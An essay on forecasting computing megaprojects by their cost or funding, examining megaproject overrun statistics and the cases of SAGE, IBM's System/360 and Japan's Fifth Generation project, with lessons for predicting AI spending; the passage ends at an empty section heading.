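# What past computing megaprojects reveal about predicting which AI efforts get funded

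## What it means to predict a computing programme from its cost or its funding

Since the 1950s governments and companies have put very large sums into computing projects, including air-defence networks, national supercomputer and AI programmes, fibre-optic cables and, in the 2020s, data centres for AI. Many of these are megaprojects, which Flyvbjerg (2014) describes in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* as ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more, take many years to build and involve many public and private parties. People make forecasts about such programmes long before anyone can test the technology, when the cost or funding is often all an outsider can quantify.

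A cost-based argument predicts whether a programme will happen by comparing its price with what someone could or would pay. One example is the argument that no company will spend a billion dollars on one model, so nobody will train a billion-dollar model. Such arguments usually rest on a spending ceiling, the most that the forecaster thinks a given payer would spend, often estimated by analogy with Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

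A funding-based argument predicts a programme's outcome from the money committed to it. For example, someone might argue that a machine will work because the government has put a billion dollars behind it, or that an idea will come to nothing because nobody has funded it.

Both arguments contain some truth, since a high price rules out some payers and nobody builds a large computer without money. But people use these arguments to predict quite different things.

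### Four outcomes and a rule for scoring

Saying that a project "happened" can mean that the money arrived (funded), that the builders completed the system (built), that the system met its technical aim (succeeded), or that investors recovered their money (paid back). The Channel tunnel between Britain and France had the first three outcomes but not the fourth. Private investors funded it, contractors built it, and Flyvbjerg calls the service fast, convenient and competitive. But construction ran 80 percent over budget, although the share offering had told investors to allow 10 percent for surprises. Revenues were half the forecast, and the internal rate of return was minus 14.5 percent. Someone who relied on the funding at the time of the share offering would have been right to predict that the tunnel would open but wrong to predict a good return.

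"Succeeded" is the hardest of the four to score, because the answer can change with the date. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing research, points out that decades often pass between a research programme and the products that use its results, and that projects which miss their original objectives can still add lasting knowledge. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites an analysis of 318 industrial megaprojects, most of them failures by budget, schedule and benefits in operation, but also cites critics who want to judge such projects over a much longer period. A longer period is reasonable for judging whether the money did any good, but risky for judging a forecast, because almost any programme produces something useful if one waits long enough. The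 fair test of success is therefore whether the programme met the aim its sponsors stated at the start, with later benefits recorded separately.

To score a forecast, we have to know who made it and when, exactly what they predicted, and what would have counted against it. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated that the largest training runs, the computations that each produce one AI model, would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend since 2016 continued. They inferred that only the best-funded organisations would then be able to pay. The extrapolation would be undermined if there were no billion-dollar run by 2027, and the inference if a poorly funded group produced a leading model. Continued spending by rich companies counts against neither, because the forecast concerns who can pay, not whether anyone will stop.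 A reader who cited the paper as evidence that AI training was about to become too expensive to continue would be adding their own cost-based argument.

### The run, the cluster and the yearly budget

AI forecasters often compare the wrong sum with what the funder can afford. The three relevant sums are the cost of one training run, the purchase price of the cluster of chips it runs on, and a company's yearly capital expenditure (capex), which is the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

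For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the training run at $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware it used at $800 million. The $40 million covers only energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Hardware loses value because newer chips provide more computation per dollar, and at the rate the paper assumes, a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. If a company buys a cluster for $800 million and starts training a year later, the cluster is worth about $580 million at the start of the run. Three months of training on all of it uses up about 8 percent of that value, or $46 million, and the company also pays for some electricity. Afterward, the company still owns the cluster and can train something else on it.

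Capex is larger still. A company that bought ten such clusters in a year and spent another $2 billion on buildings and power would report capex of $10 billion. The three sums in this invented case are about $40 million, $800 million and $10 billion, a ratio of 1 to 20 to 250.

The purchase price of the machines indicates how much capital somebody has to find before training can start, and how much they stand to lose. The cost of the training run is a better guide to whether a particular model is worth training. Comparing the $800 million purchase price with the expected income from one model makes training look far too expensive, while comparing the $40 million cost of the run with a laboratory's bank balance makes training look far too easy to fund. The buyer may also not be the laboratory, since many AI developers rent their machines from a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud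 data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The purchase then appears in the hyperscaler's capital expenditure, alongside spending unrelated to the model.

Even the smallest of the three sums depends on how it is calculated. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead of hardware prices, their estimates were about twice as high on average. When they counted all the computing that went into developing GPT-4, including experiments and failed attempts, the hardware cost rose to $90 million. They also found that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost in the four models they examined this way. A forecast of "the cost of GPT-4" could miss by a factor of two just because people define the cost differently.

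### How often large projects keep their promises

A forecaster can estimate a project's odds from how similar projects turned out, rather than from its price or backing. The past projects judged similar enough to use are called the reference class. Planners tend to resist this method. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, use that term for the habit of seeing one's own project as unique, which makes every reference class look irrelevant.

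The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who held a chair in major programme management at Oxford. In 2014 he reported that nine out of ten megaprojects overran their budgets, and summed up the record as an "iron law": "Over budget, over time, over and over again." He also estimated that about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds on cost, schedule and benefits together, by multiplying a one-in-ten success rate for each. That calculation is valid only if the three are independent, and Flyvbjerg's own evidence suggests that they are not. Across major construction projects, each extra year of delay was associated with a further 4.64 percent of cost overrun. If the same projects tend to fail on all three measures, more than one in a thousand will succeed on all three.

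A later count gives the combined rates directly, without the multiplication. In their Next Big Idea Club summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent on budget, on time and with the expected benefits. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the database holds more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries.

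The share of projects on budget is one in ten in the first account and almost one in two in the second, most likely because the accounts use different reference classes. The first covers megaprojects, while the second covers a much wider mix that probably includes many IT projects, most of which keep to their budgets. The choice of reference class can therefore change a forecaster's starting probability of staying on budget by a factor of nearly five, before they have looked at the project itself.

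Cost overruns in IT are unusually concentrated in a minority of projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate. In the worst case, a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

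The article puts 26.5 percent of observations in the tail, where costs more than doubled. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification* that this is a percentage of the 1,870 projects that went over budget, not of all projects. The tail contains 495 projects, about 11 percent of the whole sample.

Within that tail the overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. The fitted probability density falls as the cost ratio raised to the power −2.3, so the chance of exceeding a given ratio falls as that ratio to the power −1.3. The curve implies that about one in eight of the projects that more than double in cost will exceed ten times the estimate, and overruns beyond that point are more common than the curve implies. Under a bell curve, overruns that large would hardly ever occur. A possible cause, according to the study, is that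 components depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads to the parts connected to it.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project and finds that only IT has a tail of cost overruns so heavy that the average has no finite value. The average from any sample is therefore a poor guide, since one new extreme overrun can shift it. According to Percival's newsletter summary of the paper, the data cover 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. About 41 percent of the IT projects went over budget, and 18 percent did so by more than half, with an average overrun of 453 percent in that group. In 2014 Flyvbjerg had cited an overrun of 200 percent for the worst sixth of large IT projects. The two groups are defined differently, but one would expect the average among the worst cases to rise with larger samples of such a distribution.

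### Disputes over the data

These figures have drawn heavy criticism. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked an influential 2002 paper in which Flyvbjerg and two colleagues attributed cost underestimates in transport projects to delusion and deception. Their charges, as TransportXtra reports them, include an unrepresentative sample, an unreliable dataset and an ambiguous baseline. The baseline matters a great deal because a project that grows in scope after the first sketch can show a large overrun against that sketch but perhaps none against the final decision to build. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and eleven co-authors (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that good practice requires a consistent baseline and all valid and reliable data, and accused the critics of falling short on both.

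Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) raise a different objection in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showing that costs can overrun even if planners' estimates are right on average. If the errors are random, a ministry that picks the projects with the best ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs will pick too many whose costs were underestimated. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, and added random errors. When they selected the most promising 10 percent from an enlarged version of this pool, true costs exceeded the estimates by almost 40 percent, even though the model included no dishonesty. They conclude that overruns of the usual size do not prove deception, though it may still occur.

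Chapman, in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, questions whether overruns are usually so large. Chapman argues that research in this field often lacks transparent source data and independent replication, and instead uses published Swedish records covering whole populations of completed projects, 228 road and 96 rail. The median road project overran by 2.7 percent, and the median rail project came in 1.8 percent under budget. Among the road projects, 93 percent delivered their intended benefits, as did 70 percent of the rail projects. Chapman concedes that Sweden may be unusual. The median is also insensitive to a few disasters, and the median project in Flyvbjerg's IT sample was on budget too. The Swedish results are therefore good evidence against a universal iron law but much weaker evidence against heavy tails.

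Data on benefits are scarcer than data on costs. A 2021 study by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester covered 2,062 public investment projects in 104 countries, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021). For rail, the study had cost results from 265 projects but benefit results from only 74, according to Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects*. Any figure for the share of projects that deliver everything they promised, including the half of one percent, therefore deserves more doubt than the figures for cost alone.

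The IT sample also has gaps. About half of it comes from US government records. For the rest, the researchers approached 367 firms, of which only 29 agreed to take part, and they left out terminated projects because these had no final figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that both gaps make the results look too good, which seems right. Scale is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI, because no project in the sample started with a billion-dollar budget. The median estimate was $0.7 million and the largest was under $600 million. Much of the sample is business software for supply chains and company administration, and it is unclear whether a modern AI data centre belongs with such projects, with large buildings, or in a class of its own. The study covers cost and, for some projects, schedule and effort, but not whether the finished systems did what their users needed.

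### Projects that never found money

Even if every number above is correct, a larger problem is that these samples include only projects that were funded. We can use a base rate for overruns to estimate the odds that a funded project will exceed its budget, but not the odds that a proposal will be funded. For that we would need a list of proposals, including those that were never funded.

Underestimating a project's cost leads to overruns, but it may also help the project get funded. Flyvbjerg calls this the "survival of the unfittest": projects with understated costs and overstated benefits look best on paper, so they win approval. He adds that politicians, engineers, businesses and designers all have their own reasons, apart from costs and benefits, to want very large projects. On his account, a high true cost does little to prevent funding as long as the estimate is low. Eliasson and Fosgerau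 agree that selection favours underestimated projects but reject the idea that it favours the worst ones. In their model, the selected projects are still better on average than the pool they came from, however noisy the estimates. On both accounts, it is risky to infer from a programme's high final cost that nobody would have started it.

Like the samples, the historical record is skewed by selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau observe that projects have usually passed a long screening before they come to public attention. Afterwards people remember the spectacular failures and successes, while programmes that were never funded leave few records.

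Studying only famous programmes makes the cost-based argument in particular look less reliable than it is. If a sceptic dismisses 100 proposals as too expensive to be funded and five find backers, the sceptic was right 95 times, but a historian who works from famous programmes will see only the five errors. Funding-based arguments can look better or worse than they are, depending on whether successes or failures make better stories, and programmes that worked moderately well are left out either way. Famous cases therefore cannot show how likely an expensive proposal is to find a backer. They can refute the claim that nobody will ever spend more than a certain sum, and where the records are good, we can use them to find the stage, from funding to payback, at which a forecast went wrong.

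## SAGE and the IBM System/360: two large bets that were built

IBM built the computers for two of the most expensive computing programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. The US Air Force paid for the first, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network that combined radar reports and directed fighters and missiles against enemy bombers. IBM itself paid for the second, the System/360, a family of compatible computers that it announced in 1964. Well-informed critics objected to the cost of both programmes, but both were completed.

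### The case against paying for SAGE

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defence. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official Air Defense Command history, describes a review of the laboratory's work by a group of scientists in the summer of 1952. They concluded that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers. An automated system with better radar and weapons might destroy 60 to 70 percent, but would cost several billion dollars.

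Many Air Force leaders thought this was a bad use of money. One general complained of having to spend "billions on defense gadgetry" at the expense of the bomber force. In March 1953 Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that a defence that stopped 25 percent of attackers was already highly capable, and that spending massive sums to improve on it was unnecessary. The new Eisenhower administration had promised to cut spending, and its treasury secretary and budget director opposed the plan.

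These critics were arguing against the spending, not predicting that it would be refused. But a forecaster could easily have turned their objections into a prediction based on cost. In July 1953 a government committee estimated that all the necessary air-defence improvements would cost $18 to $25 billion over five years, about ten times what the Manhattan Project had cost. Anyone who used the Manhattan Project's cost as a spending ceiling would have ruled the plan out.

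That forecast would have been wrong within three months. In August Washington learned that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear bomb. McMullen writes that this news apparently ended the opposition within the administration. In October the National Security Council approved a programme of about $20 billion that included automation. The price had hardly changed, but the administration now thought that not paying for the programme was much riskier.

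SAGE also went ahead despite a cheaper alternative. The University of Michigan proposed to adapt a British naval system, and *The Emerging Shield* (Schaffel, 1991) reports that in 1952 the Air Force's director of requirements had judged the British design the only affordable way to improve the existing defences. Air Defense Command also preferred Michigan's version. But MIT's president offered to withdraw from air defence altogether if the Air Force doubted Lincoln Laboratory. Schaffel gives the Air Force's fear of losing its heavy investment in Lincoln as the main reason it dropped Michigan in the spring of 1953. In this case, the money already spent predicted the outcome better than the prices of the two systems did.

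### What the Air Force paid for and got

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Transition System for Air Defense* (1953) contains one of the first detailed cost estimates. It puts the first group of three computer centres at about $39 million, including setting up a factory, and each later centre at $9.4 million. The laboratory added 20 percent for contingencies but left out research, radars and troops, and warned that the figures gave only the order of magnitude.

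By January 1954 the plan had grown to 46 centres for $1.128 billion, or about $24.5 million each. Part of the increase came from a decision to put two computers in every centre, so one could take over if the other failed. But Lincoln Laboratory had priced a two-computer centre at $12.2 million. If the two estimates cover the same items, the estimated cost per centre had doubled in less than a year, before IBM had delivered any machines.

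The worst cost estimate was for telephone lines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had allowed $327,600 a year for each centre, or about $13 million a year for a 40-centre network. In 1956 the Air Force told Congress that the lines might cost $200 million a year or more. A bulk discount later reduced the forecast to $148 million, about eleven times the original allowance.

Software caused the longest single delay. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted it was nearly a year behind with the master program because it had too few programmers and too little time on the test computer. The first computers also had too little memory, and could track only about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400. The first centre opened in June 1958, almost 18 months after the date set in 1954.

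Nobody has a firm figure for SAGE's final cost. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning* gives a 1958 Air Force estimate of $2.195 billion through fiscal 1964. At the end of 1958 the plan was for 36 centres, so the estimate comes to about $61 million per centre, two and a half times the 1954 figure. Later estimates are much higher. IBM cites a common estimate of $8 billion, the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives more than $10 billion, and *History of Computing #1* in Dr. Dobb's gives $8 to $12 billion and adds that the true total is still classified. The figures probably differ because some include more of the radars, weapons and telephone lines than others. The Air Force's estimates from 1954 and 1958 are safer to compare with each other. They show the total nearly doubling while the planned network shrank, an increase close to the average overrun in Flyvbjerg's IT sample.

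The Air Force completed SAGE in December 1961, when the centre at Sioux City, Iowa, opened. It had dropped the seven centres due to follow. The 1954 plan called for 46 direction centres, but the finished network had 23 according to Dr. Dobb's and 27 according to IBM. The number fell partly because each computer could cover a larger area than the planners had assumed.

### A bomber defence in the missile age

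In tests, SAGE did what it was designed to do. Schaffel reports that in August 1958 a SAGE computer in New York State guided a missile launched from Florida towards a simulated bomber over the Atlantic. The network stayed in service until 1984 but never faced a real attack, so nobody knows what share of the bombers it would have stopped.

By the time SAGE was complete, bombers were no longer the main danger. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made intercontinental missiles look feasible and likely. SAGE could not detect missiles, and its centres were large concrete blocks above ground. McMullen judges that a handful of missiles could have crippled the bomber defences as well. The Air Force proposed adding computers in hardened underground centres for $272 million, but cancelled the plan in March 1960 for lack of money. In 1961 a Defense Department study recommended keeping SAGE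 only for the period before a battle began. When the last centre opened, the Air Force was already planning how to fight without it.

Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, had raised the problem in late 1952, when he suggested that Lincoln Laboratory work on defence against missiles instead. Nathan Twining, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, replied that the shift from bombers to missiles would be gradual and not complete by 1960. He was right that bombers would remain a threat, but even a few missiles could destroy the centres first and leave the way open for the bombers.

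SAGE was funded and built, though it was finished late and at about half the planned size. It partly met its technical aim, but gave little of the protection against nuclear attack that had justified the money. Of the four outcomes, payback does not apply, because the Air Force was not investing for a return.

### What the computer industry gained

IBM gained a great deal from the contract. More than 7,000 of its employees worked on SAGE at the peak. IBM credits the project with the first real-time operating system, the first display terminals with light pens, and methods for sending data over telephone lines. It reused this experience in Sabre, the first online airline reservation system. IBM says SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. That seems high, since the first production machine didn't reach an Air Force base until June 1956, though IBM was already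 earning money from development work.

Other companies benefited too. The National Research Council notes that real-time computing and magnetic core memory, which stores data in tiny magnetised rings, spread quickly from SAGE through the young industry. Ken Olsen, who had worked on SAGE, later founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which became a major computer maker.

These later benefits do not change SAGE's score for air defence. SAGE's influence is also easy to overstate. IBM lists the System/360 among the products that grew out of SAGE, but History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing* traces several of its main features, including the eight-bit byte, to Stretch, a different IBM computer.

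### Why IBM staked twice its yearly revenue

In 1961 IBM held about two-thirds of the American computer market, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. But its several lines of computers could not run each other's programs. Customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite their software for the next, and IBM had to develop and support every line separately. Its large 7000-series machines also needed replacing soon. When engineers proposed a successor in 1961, senior managers rejected it because it would have added another incompatible line. In January 1962 an internal task force recommended a single family of computers for all customers, and management agreed.

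IBM puts the cost of the System/360 at $5 billion over four years, twice its 1962 revenue of $2.5 billion. A skeptic could easily have argued against the project on the grounds that no sensible company spends two years' revenue on one product.

However, this compares a four-year total with a one-year income. Spread evenly, the spending came to $1.25 billion a year, which was half of 1962 revenue and, as revenue grew, about 39 percent of 1964 revenue. That is still an enormous share, but it covered more than research. Network Computing's *IBM's Gamble In The 60's Continues To Reap Rewards* (2004) describes the total as the cost of both development and manufacture, so part of it went into machines that customers would soon pay for.

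IBM also could not have saved the whole $5 billion by cancelling the System/360, because it would still have had to replace the 7000 series and keep its other lines up to date. The decision to build the System/360 added only the extra cost and risk of replacing everything at once.

Much of that risk came from rivals. Fred Brooks, who led the project, wrote in *The Design of Design* that stopping development of all six existing lines was the boldest decision because competitors were selling computers compatible with them. A customer might therefore be able to keep its old programs by leaving IBM. Yet keeping the existing lines was dangerous too. Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* names Remington Rand, General Electric and Honeywell as stiff competition, and quotes an executive who said that IBM staff called the project "you bet your company".

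Some people inside IBM thought the System/360 was not worth the risk to existing products. After IBM announced it, competitors argued that the company could never deliver, that the system was too expensive and that its circuits were already out of date. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but for about two years events seemed to support them.

### Late software, scarce parts and a large return

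The task force had estimated $125 million for programming, when IBM was spending $10 million a year on it. Even that was too low. IBM planned to ship the first machines in April 1965, but according to History of Computer Communications it did not have a satisfactory, stable operating system until 1968. Meanwhile, many customers either kept their old computers or made the new ones imitate the old ones, which was very slow.

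Production was also difficult. IBM decided against integrated circuits because it doubted it could make them fast enough, and chose modules with separately made transistors soldered into place. It made these modules itself because buying them would have meant giving its designs to suppliers. IBM had mostly assembled other firms' components, so it had to learn to mass-produce its own while launching six computers at once. Demand far exceeded forecasts, and Network Computing reports that IBM could not meet it, partly because its factories did not produce enough good components. In March 1966 Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's chief executive, conceded that announcing the whole range together may have been "ill advised".

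The System/360 succeeded commercially, though a forecaster judging it that month could reasonably have predicted failure. Customers had ordered more than 1,000 systems in the first month after the announcement, and they kept buying. IBM's revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1964 to $5.3 billion in 1967 and more than $7 billion by the end of the decade. IT History Society's *Happy 50th Birthday S/360!* claims that revenue doubled in 36 months, but on these figures it grew by about two-thirds between 1964 and 1967. In 1989 the System/360's descendants still brought in more than half of IBM's revenue.

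Fortune's *The Greatest Capitalist in History* (1987) adds that IBM's shares were worth $36 billion more when Watson retired in 1971 than when he took over 15 years earlier. Eight of those years came before the System/360, so it cannot account for the whole increase. Revenue and share prices also don't measure the profit on one project. But IBM's yearly revenue rose by almost $4 billion within about five years, and sales continued for decades, so the company almost certainly recovered its $5 billion.

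### Verdict on the two arguments

An argument from cost would have wrongly predicted that neither programme would be built. The Air Force and IBM each spent more than a plausible limit because they feared what would happen if they didn't. The Air Force feared a Soviet attack, and IBM feared losing its customers. Cost did affect how much the Air Force bought and when, since it slowed deliveries of SAGE computers to save money and gave up the underground centres.

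The funding-based argument does better, since both sponsors finished what they had committed to. But the 1953 commitment to SAGE poorly predicted the finished network's size, date and military value. The argument is right on all four outcomes for the System/360, but IBM had also funded Stretch, which its managers mismanaged. Early orders were better evidence than the $5 billion that the System/360 would be profitable, because they showed that customers wanted it.

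## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

Unlike the System/360, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project had government money and a ten-year plan, but no customers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided much of Japan's postwar growth, launched the project in 1982 to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Some prominent Western observers expected it to make Japan the world leader in computing. The project produced fast machines, but almost nobody outside it used them.

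### Computing by logical inference

MITI began planning in 1979, when Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with their foreign rivals. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an overview by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, who writes that the ministry now wanted to contribute original science. After more than a hundred meetings, its committee settled on computers that would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The planned prototype would have about a thousand processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

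The unit comes from logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, a complete program can be three lines long:

```
parent(aiko, kenji).
parent(kenji, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the first two lines, Aiko is a parent of Kenji, and Kenji is a parent of Yumi. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the computer matches the question to the rule, then matches the rule's two conditions to the two facts, and answers "Aiko". Each match counts as roughly one logical inference, so this answer takes three. A machine running at 100 million LIPS could answer about 33 million such questions a second.

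The planners hoped to use logic both to record expert knowledge and to divide work among several processors. Rules are a natural way to write down what an expert knows, and a program made of rules leaves the computer some freedom over the order of its steps, so different processors can work on different steps at the same time.

### Three stages and five machines

MITI and eight electronics companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project. Furukawa's overview gives the budget for each stage:

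| Stage | Fiscal years | Government budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | Basic technologies |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems |
| Final | 1989–92 | ¥24.6 billion | Complete prototype |

In the first stage, ICOT developed a single-processor workstation, the PSI, and wrote its operating system in an extended form of Prolog. In the second stage, it moved to parallel machines and found that Prolog had no way to describe work that several processors do at once. ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler logic language for this purpose, and ICOT based its own language, KL1, on it.

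KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search through alternatives, which programmers relied on. If the program above also listed a childless son of Aiko ahead of Kenji, Prolog would check whether Aiko is Yumi's grandmother by trying that son, failing, then going back to try Kenji. KL1 commits to one choice and discards the others. That makes parallel work easier to organise, but programmers who want such a search have to write it themselves.

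In the last stage, ICOT and the companies built five models of a parallel inference machine. The largest had 512 processors and another had 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives "about 1,000 processors in total", so the project reached the planned number only by counting the processors of several machines together. MITI added an eleventh year to evaluate and improve the system.

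Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, put the measured speed at 150 million LIPS, which is within the target range but near the bottom. When the project began, the best Prolog systems ran at 40,000 LIPS, according to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, which David Warren, a logic-programming researcher at the University of Bristol, wrote as the project was ending. Warren adds that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog, but he still credits ICOT with a more than thousandfold improvement.

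### What Japan announced and what it spent

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book that made the project famous in the United States. In a magazine version, *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million in "seed money" over ten years, and that participating companies were expected to match or perhaps double that sum. The total would be between $900 million and $1.35 billion, so a reader could easily think of the Fifth Generation as a billion-dollar project.

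The companies contributed staff but no money. When Ahl visited ICOT in April 1984, they had not yet given any funds, but they had supplied 35 of its 42 researchers and part-time work by about 100 other people (Ahl, 1984, *Progress on the project*). According to Furukawa's later account, MITI covered the entire budget every year. Many of the companies had at first thought the project too idealistic, and ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told Ahl that firms wanting short-term benefits did not need a national project.

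Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the final cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of about 130 yen to the dollar. The dollar figure is close to the $450 million the government had announced, but only because the yen had risen. In 1984, Ahl equated a yearly budget of ¥5.1 billion with "over $22 million", or about 230 yen to the dollar. At that rate, the $450 million that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported was worth roughly ¥100 billion, so the government spent only about half that amount in yen.

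Ishikawa's total averages about $38 million a year over 11 years. IBM spent about 30 times as much per year on the System/360 two decades earlier, when the dollar was worth more.

### Forecasts of Japanese dominance

Feigenbaum and McCorduck based their argument on the project's funding, Japan's lack of natural resources, its respect for education, and the alliance of government, universities and companies behind the plan. They treated this national commitment as strong evidence about the outcome. They wrote that even partial success would put Japan in "a position of distant leadership" in the world's information business, and they thought the odds of success were better than sceptical Americans believed.

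The book was more urgent. According to *The great race*, an August 1983 review in the Christian Science Monitor, it claimed that the United States was two to three years ahead but was "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day". The reviewer wrote that, if the project stayed on schedule, Fuchi's 40 researchers would introduce machines capable of intelligent reasoning within ten years, and that the country that did so could become pre-eminent economically and strategically.

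Feigenbaum had a professional interest in the alarm over Japan's plan. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and American funding for AI had fallen sharply in the 1970s. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Colin Garvey, a historian of AI, writes that Feigenbaum praised the plan in a speech at its launch conference in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum used the threat from Japan to win back funding that promises about AI could no longer attract. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon started their own programmes, partly in response. Feigenbaum's motive did not make his forecast wrong, but it gave readers in 1983 a reason to seek a second opinion.

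John McCarthy, who had created Lisp, the main programming language of American AI, assessed the project in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He had little doubt that ICOT, the institute running the project, would build parallel machines for logic programs, which he considered a straightforward engineering task. But he doubted that it could shift computing towards intelligent handling of knowledge in ten years, because some of the goals, including common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common-sense reasoning, the answer was "no-one".

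McCarthy also explained why Apollo was a bad model for AI research. Apollo's managers had a fairly precise plan from the start and could cut anything that did not serve it. He argued that the same discipline would be disastrous in AI, because nobody could tell in advance which research would matter.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, was also doubtful, and in effect used earlier AI promises as a reference class. As Garvey recounts, Weizenbaum pointed out in an October 1983 review of the book that two leading American researchers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had made nearly identical claims in 1958. They had announced that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. A quarter of a century later, Japan was promising much the same for the 1990s.

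Fuchi was more cautious than his American promoters. Feigenbaum had suggested that the new computers might manage energy or improve fishing fleets' catches. Fuchi told Ahl that it was unrealistic to expect such results from the first ten years, and that he had long held "a very skeptical opinion of AI".

### Why the machines found no users

MITI's planners fixed the method before they knew whether it would work. Funding came in stages, and ICOT says that the results of each stage shaped the budget and detailed plans for the next. This should have allowed a change of course, but Warren found the programme inflexible, with its duration, phases, milestones and hardware set in advance, as if for developing an industrial product. Most of the staff were also on three-year loans from their companies, and ICOT could not choose the majority of them.

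The two findings are compatible because ICOT could justify each new budget by meeting technical milestones, without showing that anyone wanted the result.

ICOT made a large change by replacing Prolog with KL1, but Warren thought this took the project further from its original aim. Programmers now had to describe the parallel work themselves, which was a heavy burden in the complex reasoning programs the machines were meant to run. He preferred a system that found the parallel parts of an ordinary logic program automatically. His own group was developing one, so he was not neutral. His description of the extra work is still convincing, because KL1 programmers had to write searches that Prolog performs on its own.

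The hardware was a second problem. ICOT designed its machines specially for logic languages, while chip makers were improving ordinary processors every year. Warren reports that by the end of the project, commercial processors ran logic programs at least as fast as ICOT's PSI workstations. He thought several parallel computers already on sale might come close to the speed of the big inference machines if somebody ported ICOT's software to them. Similar competition from mass-market chips later defeated most special-purpose computers.

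In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), another reviewer expected the software to outlast the hardware and asked ICOT, "Did you really need to build five?"

The special hardware also kept users away from the software. MITI released ICOT's programs for free in 1992, but Kahaner reports that the large ones ran only on ICOT machines. A version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning KL1 but too slow and limited for serious work. MITI then funded a two-year follow-on project to move the software to standard machines. By then the main project was over, and outsiders had spent a decade writing programs in other languages.

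ICOT produced demonstrations in legal reasoning, chip design, genetics and theorem proving, but Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that none had gone into regular use. They concluded that the Japanese computer makers lost their enthusiasm because there were no applications that customers found effective and because the project relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. Ten years earlier, Feigenbaum had expected the same project to transform the world economy.

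In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper said this happened because the project kept pursuing logic machines, which had seemed a wise choice in 1982, even after the industry had moved in another direction. Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

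### The case for the defence

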